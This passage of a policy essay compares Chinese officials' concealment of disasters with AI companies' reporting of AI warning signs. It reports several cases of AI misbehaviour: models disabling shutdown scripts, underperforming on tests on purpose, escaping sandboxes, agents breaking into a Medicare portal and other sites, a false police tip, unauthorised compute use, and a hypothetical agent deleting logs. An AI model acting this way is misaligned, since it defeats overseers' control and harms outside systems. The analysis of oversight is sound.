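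Puerto Rico's first toll was about 2 per cent of the later one, whereas Zhengzhou had reported about a quarter of its 380 dead and missing when its superiors began pressing for better figures. The comparison is a little unfair to Puerto Rico, because its later figure includes people who died for lack of power or medical care, and nobody has made a similar estimate for Zhengzhou. Puerto Rico's count still shows how badly a government can undercount without concealing deaths. Many doctors there had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster, and did not mention the hurricane on the certificate. A low early count is therefore poor evidence of concealment by itself, and the case against Zhengzhou's officials rests on the deaths they knew about and withheld.

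Puerto Rico's government also kept to its low death toll for months after journalists and scholars had published much higher ones, so reluctance to revise an embarrassing number is not peculiar to China. But in Puerto Rico, outsiders could challenge the official toll. The deaths were in a civil register, news organisations went to court for the records and won, and outside researchers published their own estimates. In Zhengzhou, reporters had orders to use the official figures, and it took a State Council team to check them.

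India offers a closer parallel to the blue-sky days. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, as Ruihai chose and paid its safety assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that these auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. The auditors had misreported pollution even though India has competitive elections and a freer press than China.

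### When concealment is likely

None of these studies gives a rate of concealment. Two of them count the cities with suspicious data over months or years, 61 of 111 in one study and 33 of 74 in the other, but not the proportion of reports that were false. Both counts also concern air pollution, and officials may have considered lying about pollution more forgivable than lying about deaths.

The variation within each study is more useful. The same local governments that under-reported PM10 gave much more accurate figures for other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Officials seem to have lied selectively, where a number affected their grade and they controlled the only measurement their superiors would see. They had more to hide where the air was dirtier. In terms of the earlier model, the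 central government had penalised officials for reporting bad news without making it likely that anyone would discover a false figure.

Giving superiors a second source of information, either an automatic monitor or an auditor who knew that somebody would recheck the reading, worked better than appeals to honesty. It worked even though the officials and their ambitions stayed much the same. Pollution readings arrive every day, so researchers can compare thousands of them with what honestly reported readings should look like. A single emergency is harder to study this way. A warning about a new danger may come only once, with nothing to compare it with, and if an official withholds it, none of these methods would reveal that it had existed.

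## Whether later reforms have made honest reporting safer

The automated air monitors worked because they made false figures likely to be discovered. Since 2020 China has rewritten its laws on epidemics and other emergencies. Each change can affect an official's choice by reducing what the official loses by reporting bad news (*R*), raising the chance that hidden news comes out (*p*), or raising the penalty if it does (*L*). A heavier penalty is the easiest of these to write into law, but it often has little effect on its own.

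| Reform | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit for reporting unexplained diseases, now in law | No clear change | Higher, because Beijing must be told | Higher |
| Immunity for false alarms about diseases | Lower | No change | No change |
| Automatic disease surveillance | Lower, because a computer raises the alarm | Higher | No change |
| Rewards for first reporters | Slightly lower for doctors | Slightly higher | No change |
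| Pressure to publish accident investigations | No change | Higher for mistakes, but not for hidden accidents | Higher for governments that withhold reports |

### What the new laws require

The most important changes came late. The National Health Commission published a draft revision of the Infectious Diseases Law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass a revision until April 2025. Yang attributes the delay mainly to zero-COVID, the policy of stamping out every outbreak, which occupied China's leaders until they abandoned it in December 2022. The revised law took effect in September 2025. The Public Health Emergency Response Law, which also covers mass poisonings, followed in November.

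The Infectious Diseases Law closes several of the gaps that mattered in Wuhan. Hospitals must enter a new or unexplained disease in the direct reporting system within two hours, a requirement that was only a technical standard in 2019. The local disease-control centre then has two hours to check the report and pass it on. The local disease-control department must then alert its own government, the level above and the national health authorities at the same time, so a mayor can no longer lawfully keep the news within the city.

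The law also bans anyone from interfering with a report, which appears to cover the approvals that Wuhan's hospitals had needed before entering a case. A hospital that conceals an outbreak now faces a warning and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. In serious cases, the hospital and the staff responsible can lose their licences. A manager who telephones the local centre instead of using the system therefore risks a penalty, but the city's leaders can still damage that manager's career more than a fine can.

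Governments at county level and above can now impose the controls meant for plague and cholera before anyone has identified a disease. They must at the same time inform the level above them, which can overrule them. Yang considers this legal basis for acting under uncertainty perhaps the most direct correction to the hesitation in Wuhan. But it may also give mayors another reason to hope that nobody reports an unexplained cluster, since one can now lead straight to quarantines and closed businesses.

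The 2024 Emergency Response Law still covers floods and industrial accidents, while the health laws take precedence on matters they cover. Because the Emergency Response Law also punishes failing to prevent an emergency, an honest report can still be evidence against the person who makes it.

### Immunity for false alarms

Under the Infectious Diseases Law, a person or institution that reports an outbreak bears no legal liability if investigators rule it out. According to Yang, legislators also highlighted an immunity mechanism when they debated the Public Health Emergency Response Law. Of the reforms, immunity most directly reduces the risk of reporting.

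For the earlier official who thought a danger 20 per cent likely to be real, silence carried an expected loss of 0.8 and reporting 1.8, including 0.8 for a possible false alarm. Immunity brings the cost of reporting down to 1, but the official still stays silent. If better surveillance also raises the chance of exposure from 50 to 70 per cent, hiding the danger costs

0.2 × 0.7 × 8 = 1.12,

and the official reports it. Without immunity, 1.12 would have been too little to outweigh 1.8. In this example, neither reform works without the other.

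Immunity from legal liability does not clearly protect a doctor from being disciplined by an employer. Ai Fen's reprimand came from her own hospital's disciplinary office, and nobody took her to court. The law is also meant for people who report to a hospital or the disease-control authorities, whereas Li Wenliang wrote to former classmates. Deliberately inventing or spreading false information about an outbreak still carries a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, and the police can add their own penalties. Li had not set out to deceive anyone, so he would have a good defence under the law as written. But the investigators found that his reprimand was also improper under the rules of 2020, and the police had issued it anyway.

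Under warning rules issued in July 2025, disease-control centres at every level can publish notices about health risks, though the local government must still decide whether to issue a formal warning. This is an improvement on January 2020, when even China CDC had no authority to warn the public, but a local centre would need some courage to contradict its mayor.

### More ways for Beijing to hear of an outbreak

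China also relies less on doctors to recognise and report a new disease. A 2024 policy set out to combine signals from hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and the environment, and surveillance rules from December 2025 put this into practice. According to Yang, hospitals must now track unexplained illnesses, groups of symptoms and visits to fever clinics, while the authorities watch online medicine sales and public discussion. Residents can report suspicions through hotlines and WeChat, China's main messaging app.

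China now has eight monitoring systems and more than 40,000 laboratories able to identify the germs that cause infectious diseases, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In December 2025 one system in Shanghai flagged three pneumonia patients who lived in the same community. Investigators found no close contact or common exposure between them and ruled out an outbreak within 24 hours. No doctor had to risk being wrong, because a computer made the connection, whereas in Wuhan it had taken an alert doctor to connect three sick members of one family.

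This is a single example, chosen by state media, of a false alarm that embarrassed nobody. Local investigators also decided when to close the case, and that decision might have been harder if the cluster had been real and the city's annual political meetings were about to begin. Sensitive systems also produce many false alarms. Shanghai can afford to investigate them, but a poor county may start to ignore them.

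The government has taken some steps to address the more innocent causes of failure to report. In 2024 health authorities across the country held emergency drills that prioritised clusters of unexplained pneumonia, a reporting category many doctors had not known about. A new National Disease Control and Prevention Administration has more authority over local centres than China CDC had, although its network of local bureaus was not complete until September 2024. But the Infectious Diseases Law keeps disease reporting under territorial management.

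### Paying the first person to report

In February 2026 the national health agencies introduced rewards for whoever first reports a major outbreak. Each person can receive up to 10,000 yuan per outbreak, according to a bulletin from 国家传染病医学中心 (2026), China's national medical centre for infectious diseases. Recipients also get priority for professional honours.

Anhui province issued its own detailed rules that September. It pays 10,000 yuan for reporting a disease new to China or the world, and 8,000 for reporting others such as plague or SARS. People can report by telephone or text message. Doctors can qualify by telling their own hospital, so a manager who withholds the report cannot take the credit. Staff of private laboratories are also eligible.

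Anhui pays for early reporting only if it prevented large-scale spread and the national agencies then commended the province for it. A doctor whose superiors ignored the warning until the disease had spread would get nothing. Zhang Jixian, who reported the sick family in Wuhan, would not have qualified. A doctor who raises a reasonable false alarm gets nothing either. The scheme needs to encourage doctors to speak up early, but it rewards them only when the whole province responds successfully, which is partly outside their control.

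### Publishing what went wrong

For accidents, the government has recently put more effort into publishing investigations than into protecting people who report. In February 2026 the Ministry of Emergency Management announced measures against local governments that withhold their findings. Caixin cited a fatal 2024 school fire in Henan, whose investigation report came out almost two years late.

The ministry promised random checks and said central inspectors would assess whether local governments publish their reports, according to GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026). Officials may not withdraw a report a few days after releasing it, or refuse to publish one because it contains trade secrets. The ministry will also treat it as falsification if they wrongly classify a workplace accident as a natural disaster or a crime. That would discourage false reports like the one about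 the aluminium works in Dengfeng.

Fire investigations have also come under closer national control. Local reports on the more serious fatal fires must now pass a national review before local authorities consider them, according to a Xinhua story in the newspaper 贵阳晚报 (2026). The aim is to stop officials from playing down what happened.

None of this helps if nobody reports the accident. On 4 March 2026, five days after the ministry's announcement, a worker died in a machinery accident on a building site in Shenzhen. The companies involved took the victim to hospital and arranged compensation privately. The authorities confirmed the death on 14 April, after a tip-off, according to the Longgang district government's *龙岗南湾深圳国际综合物流枢纽中心项目（C2）一标段“3·4”一般机械伤害死亡事故调查报告* (2026). A tip-off had also exposed the hidden death in Tumxuk. Protecting informants may therefore do more to raise *p* than publishing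 reports. The Infectious Diseases Law requires officials to keep informants' identities secret and reward accurate tips about violations, but only for disease control.

There is less evidence of change in chemical safety and the response to natural hazards, the areas that failed in Tianjin and Zhengzhou. Officials set new tasks for supervising dangerous chemicals in February 2026, according to *National Video Conference on Safety Supervision of Hazardous Chemicals* (2026). The State Council's investigation of the 2026 mountain collapse in Chongqing may show whether local governments now respond to natural hazards faster.

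### Altered blood tests in Tianshui

A mass poisoning in 2025 shows in more detail how health officials behave under pressure. Kitchen staff at a private kindergarten in Tianshui, Gansu province, had been colouring food with industrial pigments, one of which was about a fifth lead by weight. Tests eventually found raised lead levels in 247 of the 251 children and in 28 staff members.

A local hospital had evidence of this well before the public did. Seven of the children had abnormal results there between May 2024 and June 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Abnormal blood lead levels in children detected in hospital, results were modified* (2025). Investigators compared the laboratory's original data with the hospital's records and found that staff had lowered the two highest readings. Sixth Tone's *Gansu Kindergarten Poisoning* (2025) gives the figures in micrograms per litre:

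| Child | Original result | Altered result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 440.14 | 103 |
| Second | 292.37 | 42.37 |

The second result fell by exactly 250, with its decimals unchanged, as if somebody had subtracted a round number. China Daily reported that the laboratory had improperly changed lead results before. The hospital also failed to report the cluster, according to Caixin's *Dozens of Officials Probed in Kindergarten Lead-Poisoning Scandal* (2025). Altering the results was false reporting, but the failure to report the cluster could have been concealment or negligence. The published accounts do not establish a motive for the alteration or the failure to report.

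*8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels* (Ma and Zhou, 2025) says the district's police and market regulators received a report about the children on 1 July 2025. The provincial disease-control centre then tested 267 children and staff, but left the samples standing for more than two hours without shaking them properly, which distorted the results. *China lead poisoning* (Dang) says the centre manipulated the tests. The official wording, as given in Saudi Gazette, is that its staff "did not take the work seriously" and seriously violated procedures, which is closer to negligence. But some of the centre's senior officials tried to avoid responsibility once the investigation began.

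Parents bypassed the local laboratories by taking their children to hospitals in Xi'an, in the neighbouring province. According to KEYT, an American broadcaster, one mother said that officials in Tianshui had called her child's lead level normal, but the hospital in Xi'an measured 528, which counts as severe poisoning. Like the air monitors, the hospitals in Xi'an supplied a measurement that local officials did not control. Parents could get one because lead is a known poison with a standard test. No such test existed for COVID-19 when the first patients fell ill in Wuhan, so their families did not have this option.

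Gansu published its findings on 20 July, less than three weeks after the first report to the police. The province criticised its own disease-control centre and treated altering the tests as misconduct in its own right, which nobody had publicly done with the hiding of deaths in Zhengzhou. Ten senior officials came under investigation, including Tianshui's party secretary and mayor.

That raises the penalty for failure as well as for lying. A mayor elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a poisoning would lead to an investigation even if every test result were honest. Public discussion was also limited. A WeChat article that called the affair the failure of an entire system has since disappeared, according to China Digital Times.

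The poisoning came to light before either new health law took effect, so it cannot show whether the laws work. But more than five years after the outbreak in Wuhan, that example had still not been enough to make a hospital report bad news.

### How much better the next response might be

Yang gives a "qualified yes" on whether China will handle the next new disease better than it handled COVID-19, because it has stronger institutions, better surveillance and a legal basis for acting before scientists are certain. He expects the improvement to show mostly in the middle and later stages of an outbreak. The first uncertain days remain the hardest test, because the reforms strengthen a system in which the party still leads and local officials can still suffer for reporting bad news. The new laws ban concealment, but he thinks they cannot remove officials' career incentives to conceal.

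Automatic reporting gives some reason for more optimism, because it does not need officials to become braver or more honest. The Infectious Diseases Law calls for a system that collects diagnoses and laboratory results automatically, as the air monitors do with their readings. If Wuhan had had one, the report that Ai Fen circled in red might have reached the national database without anyone's permission. To stop it, a local official would have had to tamper with the data, which is riskier than failing to make a telephone call.

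This argument is fairly convincing for reports from hospitals to Beijing, provided the data really are sent automatically and somebody looks at them. It is much weaker for warnings to the public, which national leaders delayed in January 2020. The new law requires the authorities to publish information about outbreaks promptly and accurately, but it relies on governments to discipline their own departments and the governments below them. The State Council has no government above it to enforce that duty if national leaders withhold information.

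## How AI companies must report warning signs, and how they have done so

Chinese hospitals must now report an unidentified disease within two hours, but AI companies have no such deadline for reporting an AI warning sign. An AI warning sign is evidence, found before serious harm occurs, that an AI system has a dangerous capability or acts against instructions. A company must report a serious cyberattack within hours, but Chinese rules mostly let it decide whether to tell anyone about a worrying test result.

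### Hours to report an attack

The CAC, China's internet regulator, sets the strictest deadlines in its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one, so they cover practically every AI company with an online product. The deadlines below are from China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

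| Who reports | First report | Next step up, for graver incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, if critical infrastructure is affected | 1 hour, to the cyberspace authority and the police | Half an hour |
| Bodies under the central government | 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | 1 hour |
| Everyone else, including most AI companies | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace authority | 1 hour |

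An ordinary AI company's report should therefore reach Beijing within five hours, passing through one office on the way, compared with seven hours for news of a factory accident. The CAC's chain skips the county and the city, so a mayor proud of a local AI company cannot delay the report.

A company that does not yet know what caused an incident can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. If a late, incomplete, false or misleading report leads to serious harm, the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. Regulators may reduce or waive penalties for a company that followed the rules and tried to limit the damage. In the earlier model, this leniency lowers *R*, what a company stands to lose by reporting, but a company cannot count on it because regulators are free to refuse it.

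The deadlines apply only to incidents above the lowest of four grades. A leak of more than a million people's personal data qualifies, for example, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An earlier draft of the grading guide gave the top grade to incidents that involved data on more than 100 million people or direct losses of more than 100 million yuan. An attack that spread illegal content through a government website or a major platform could also reach the top grade, even without damaging equipment or costing anyone money, if social media users reposted the content more than 100,000 times.

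For AI warning signs, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. An incident is an event that has already harmed a network, a system or data, with bad effects on the country, society or the economy. A model that plans a working cyberattack in a laboratory doesn't meet this definition, because it hasn't harmed anything. The deadline also starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it never starts for an incident recorded only in agents' logs that the company doesn't read.

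The CAC seems to have written the rules mainly for the victims of attacks. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from a Chinese law firm, describes persistent attacks by skilled hacking groups as the background to the rules, and reports must include leads on possible attackers and any ransom demanded. If an AI company's agent breaks into somebody else's system, the system's owner clearly has to report it, but it is less clear whether the AI company does, although it must tell the police at once about a possible crime. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) adds that the rules implement duties already in China's laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, which legislators did not write for AI agents.

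### Guidance written for AI

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services on 22 September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and rank their severity by the importance of the service and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, groups the incidents into three broader types: harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. The highest of the four severity levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second-highest includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data.

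The guidelines advise a company to prepare response teams and drills, and to monitor its models' inputs and outputs in real time. When something goes wrong, the company should contain the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators. Practice guidelines are advice, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if a binding rule, such as the CAC's, also applies. The newsletter therefore overstates the guidelines' force when it describes the notification as a requirement.

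The guidelines deal with familiar problems. AI Safety in China found brief references in them to AI-driven cyberattacks, but none to other dangerous misuse or to people losing control of a system. A company that followed the advice on monitoring would still be more likely to notice an agent behaving strangely, even in a way nobody had anticipated.

The government had already listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention" in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The listing is weak evidence of that, and Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response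 for AI is rather better evidence. But neither the listing nor Xi's speech specifies what an engineer should report, to whom or by when.

### The 2026 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most direct official treatment of warning signs. The committee released it under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" as a separate risk. To finish a task, a model may obtain access or resources without permission, get round safeguards, deceive the people testing it or hide what it can do.

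A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some performed worse on purpose, or disguised what they had done, once they detected that they were in a test.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores, and intruded into real outside systems.

The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the box names no company. If that was the source, Chinese officials learned about an important danger from an American company's incident. TC260 also warns that such behaviour can make safety tests unreliable. This goes well beyond its emergency guidelines of a year earlier.

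The framework is still only guidance. In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company even though it is not compulsory. That gives it some force, because few Chinese technology companies would want to fall visibly short of a standard their regulator helped to write. But regulators can measure only what they can see, and early warning signs usually appear inside the company.

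Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to draft the framework, described a combination of self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Rechecking worked well with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Spot checks will not find much until somebody can run those tests.

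### Which duties bind

Chinese regulators examine some AI systems before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, the provider of a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. These checks would not necessarily show whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen.

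The measures also apply to services, while much of the danger may first appear in research. According to AI Safety in China, an article in Science co-written by staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek explains that Chinese regulation concentrates on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. The article describes this as good for innovation but suggests more caution with the most advanced models. For now, a company can find a dangerous capability during research and keep the model for internal use, so the model never reaches the stage at which a regulator would examine it.

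| Rule or guidance | Binding on companies? | Does it cover a dangerous test result before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| CAC incident reporting rules (2025) | Yes | No, because an incident requires harm |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes, for public services | Only through the assessment before launch, which is mostly about content, rights and reliability |
| Rules on software flaws (2021) | Yes | Only if the danger is a flaw in a product |
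| TC260 emergency guidelines (2025) | No | Not directly, though they recommend monitoring that might reveal one |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | No | It names AI security as an area to monitor |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | It describes the danger but cannot compel a report |

The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 does not fill the gap. It has a new article on AI, but AI Safety in China classes this as a policy signal that creates no binding duties for developers. The duty to report signs of a coming emergency under the general emergency law might apply in theory, but a company could easily argue that a laboratory result is not such a sign.

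### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

China's rules on software flaws require companies to report a danger before anyone has been hurt. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product has had two days to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not an attacker has used it. If the flaw is in a component that someone else made, the company must also tell the maker immediately.

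The ministry soon penalised Alibaba Cloud, one of China's largest technology companies, over this. On 24 November 2021 one of the company's engineers told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, about a flaw in Log4j, a free Apache program that companies worldwide use to record what their software does. The flaw could let attackers take control of a server remotely. The ministry heard about it from another cybersecurity organisation on 9 December, 15 days after Apache did, and the flaw became public the same day. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its system for sharing information on cyber threats. The company said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

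Alibaba Cloud's failure was reporting the flaw late to the ministry. The rules required it to tell Apache at once, so they don't support reading the punishment as a response to telling foreigners first. The company's explanation is believable, because engineers find many flaws and can't know on the first day which one will matter to the whole internet. The two-day limit doesn't allow for this uncertainty, so a company that wants to be safe has to report nearly everything.

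The engineer had, however, told the people who could fix the program, and the company still lost its place in the partnership. Other companies could reasonably conclude that a warning that helps everybody will not protect them if they fail to tell the ministry. That should make them quicker to report to the government, but perhaps more hesitant to warn anyone else.

If an AI model discovers a flaw in a company's product, the rules require the company to report the flaw. They do not obviously require it to report that it now has a model that can find such flaws, though that may be more important.

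### ROME: a warning sign that researchers published

In a technical paper at the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba voluntarily disclosed that ROME, their AI agent for software tasks, had done things nobody asked for during training, including using the company's computing resources without authorisation and getting past the limits of its test environment. The first alarm came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training data, and the researchers suspected an ordinary security problem until they matched the alerts to the agent's activity.

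Alibaba's ordinary network security treated the agent's traffic like any other traffic, and it detected the behaviour before the people training the agent did. Like the air monitors, the firewall could detect a problem without anyone first suspecting one.

The disclosure is good evidence that Chinese researchers can publish an alarming fact about their own company's system, and no rule appears to have forced them to. But they had something to gain, because the episode helped justify the safety training they went on to describe, and academic readers reward an interesting failure. A product team with a launch date would find the same discovery much less welcome. The paper gives no date for the alarm, so readers cannot calculate how long the researchers took to publish, and it is not publicly known whether they told a regulator.

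### DeepSeek's tests and the record in 2026

DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable models made it famous in early 2025, has been less open. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including whether they can copy themselves and help with cyberattacks, but has not published the results. If it did run these tests, it was keeping a pledge that it and 16 other Chinese companies made in December 2024 to assess models before release and continue testing them afterwards.

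DeepSeek may have stayed silent because the results were dull, because they were bad, or because they contained details that would help an attacker. None of the binding rules described above clearly required it to publish the results or pass them to a regulator, so its silence does not count as concealment in the strict sense, even if the results were alarming.

Outsiders can test Chinese models that developers make available to download. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with links to the government, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models and found that more than half showed some tendency to copy themselves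 without authorisation. Both institutions published their findings.

These tests resemble the ones that parents in Tianshui obtained from hospitals in Xi'an, in that the company being tested did not control the result. But the tests come too late to give the most useful warning, because outsiders can download a model only after its release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.

In 2026, much of the news about how Chinese companies handle AI risk concerned precautions. Briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from that autumn covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on the use of Kimi models in cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek has presumably seen its own models do this, so its work is a small disclosure, but a general one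 that doesn't identify a specific incident anyone would have to explain.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests advanced models independently. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An update in August reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. So there were plenty of general warnings in China that year.

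Detailed accounts of a specific company losing control of a specific agent were much rarer. ROME remains the clearest Chinese example. Chinese agents may misbehave less, or, as the American experience suggests, companies may not know what their agents have done until they search old records.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. Before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get private data from another Australian institution.

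The delay is unusually well documented because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | Up to 54 |
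| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 4 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies hear of it | 4 |

The first 54 days were a delay in detection. OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and there is no sign that it knew earlier. Better monitoring in June would have helped, but a shorter legal deadline would not have.

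OpenAI then took 29 days to report the incident, which is harder to excuse. It had to check what the agent had done and which files it had read, but that would hardly take a month if the company treated it as urgent. It could have told the agency within a day that something had happened and sent the details later, as the CAC's rules allow. The documents establish only that OpenAI knew by 12 August, so the delay may have been longer.

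OpenAI eventually emailed an address meant for tips from the public, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. The email was fairly candid. It said that a model had run commands on the server, read internal files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability". The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A phone call to the head of cybersecurity would have been faster.

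The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from that inbox to the prime minister's office. Officials spent some of this time confirming the flaw and fixing the system, but they also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Like officials in the Chinese cases, they evidently wanted to control the timing of bad news, though parliament could later obtain the messages. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

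China's four-hour limit is far shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took, but it might not have applied. The agent apparently took no personal records and did little lasting damage, so the breach could have fallen below the CAC's threshold. Chinese officials could still have graded it higher under the draft grading guide's broad category for threats to national security.

American law may not have required a quick report either. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a break-in at a statistics website poses no such risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, an assurance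 that the American and Chinese deadlines do not provide by themselves.

### What the companies disclosed later

OpenAI had already been criticised for staying silent about another incident. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but in Fortune's account the accusation was about executives, so the denial does not address it.

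The employees' account is anonymous, and OpenAI may have had a different account that it did not give. If the employees were right, people inside the company had detected the problem, but their superiors preferred that nobody outside know about it. Ai Fen described much the same thing at her hospital in Wuhan. Censors removed her interview, whereas Reuters could publish what the OpenAI employees said.

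On 16 September, about a week after Fortune's article, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unwanted ways. It also released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part in the publication, though investigating six cases would take more than a week, so OpenAI must have begun before the article appeared.

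OpenAI disclosed four more cases on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", its most serious grade, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

In a similar case in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it probably didn't mislead any detectives. Fortune reported in October that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

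Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, so the reporting delay could have been anything from a day to most of that period. If staff found the tip in September and called the police the next morning, they had monitored the model badly but reported honestly, whereas if they found it in July, they had knowingly delayed reporting it.

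On 9 October Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, including some run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a sacrifice for a company that trains agents to use the internet, and it makes the disclosure more convincing.

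Both companies told the public far more about their agents than any Chinese developer is known to have done. But reporters, police or foreign governments were already involved in some of the cases, so it is hard to say how much the companies would have disclosed otherwise. The companies also searched their own records and chose what to publish, so if a case is missing from the list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company overlooked it or chose to leave it out.

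## What the cases predict about AI warning signs

Suppose a private AI company in a provincial capital plans to release a new agent in a week. An engineer gives the agent 400 test tasks, each with an instruction not to use a certain administrator password. In six tasks the agent uses the password anyway, and in two of those it deletes the log entry recording it. The engineer finds out from a second log that the agent cannot access. The test ran on an isolated machine, so nobody was harmed.

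No binding Chinese rule clearly requires the company to tell anyone, so what happens next depends on whoever has the result. The percentages below are judgements based on the earlier cases, not measurements.

| Stage | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of getting this far | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer sees a safety problem and tells a manager | 80% | 80% | Doctors in Anhui and Wuhan |
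| The manager gives the company's leaders an accurate account | 75% | 60% | Wuhan Central Hospital |
| The company tells a regulator before launch | 15% | 9% | Ruihai and its safety assessors |
| The provincial regulator tells the CAC in Beijing | 70% | 6% | Wuhan's health officials |
| The CAC tells national leaders | 50% | 3% | The first experts sent to Wuhan |
| National leaders warn the public before launch | 10% | 0.3% | Beijing after 14 January 2020 |

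### From the engineer to the company's leaders

The engineer could easily file the six failures as an ordinary bug. Most of the doctors in Anhui had never heard of the reporting category for unexplained pneumonia, and AI engineers have had even less time to learn what counts as a warning sign. But an engineer who recognises the problem will probably tell a manager, as Zhang Jixian and Ai Fen did at their hospitals, because doing so is easy.

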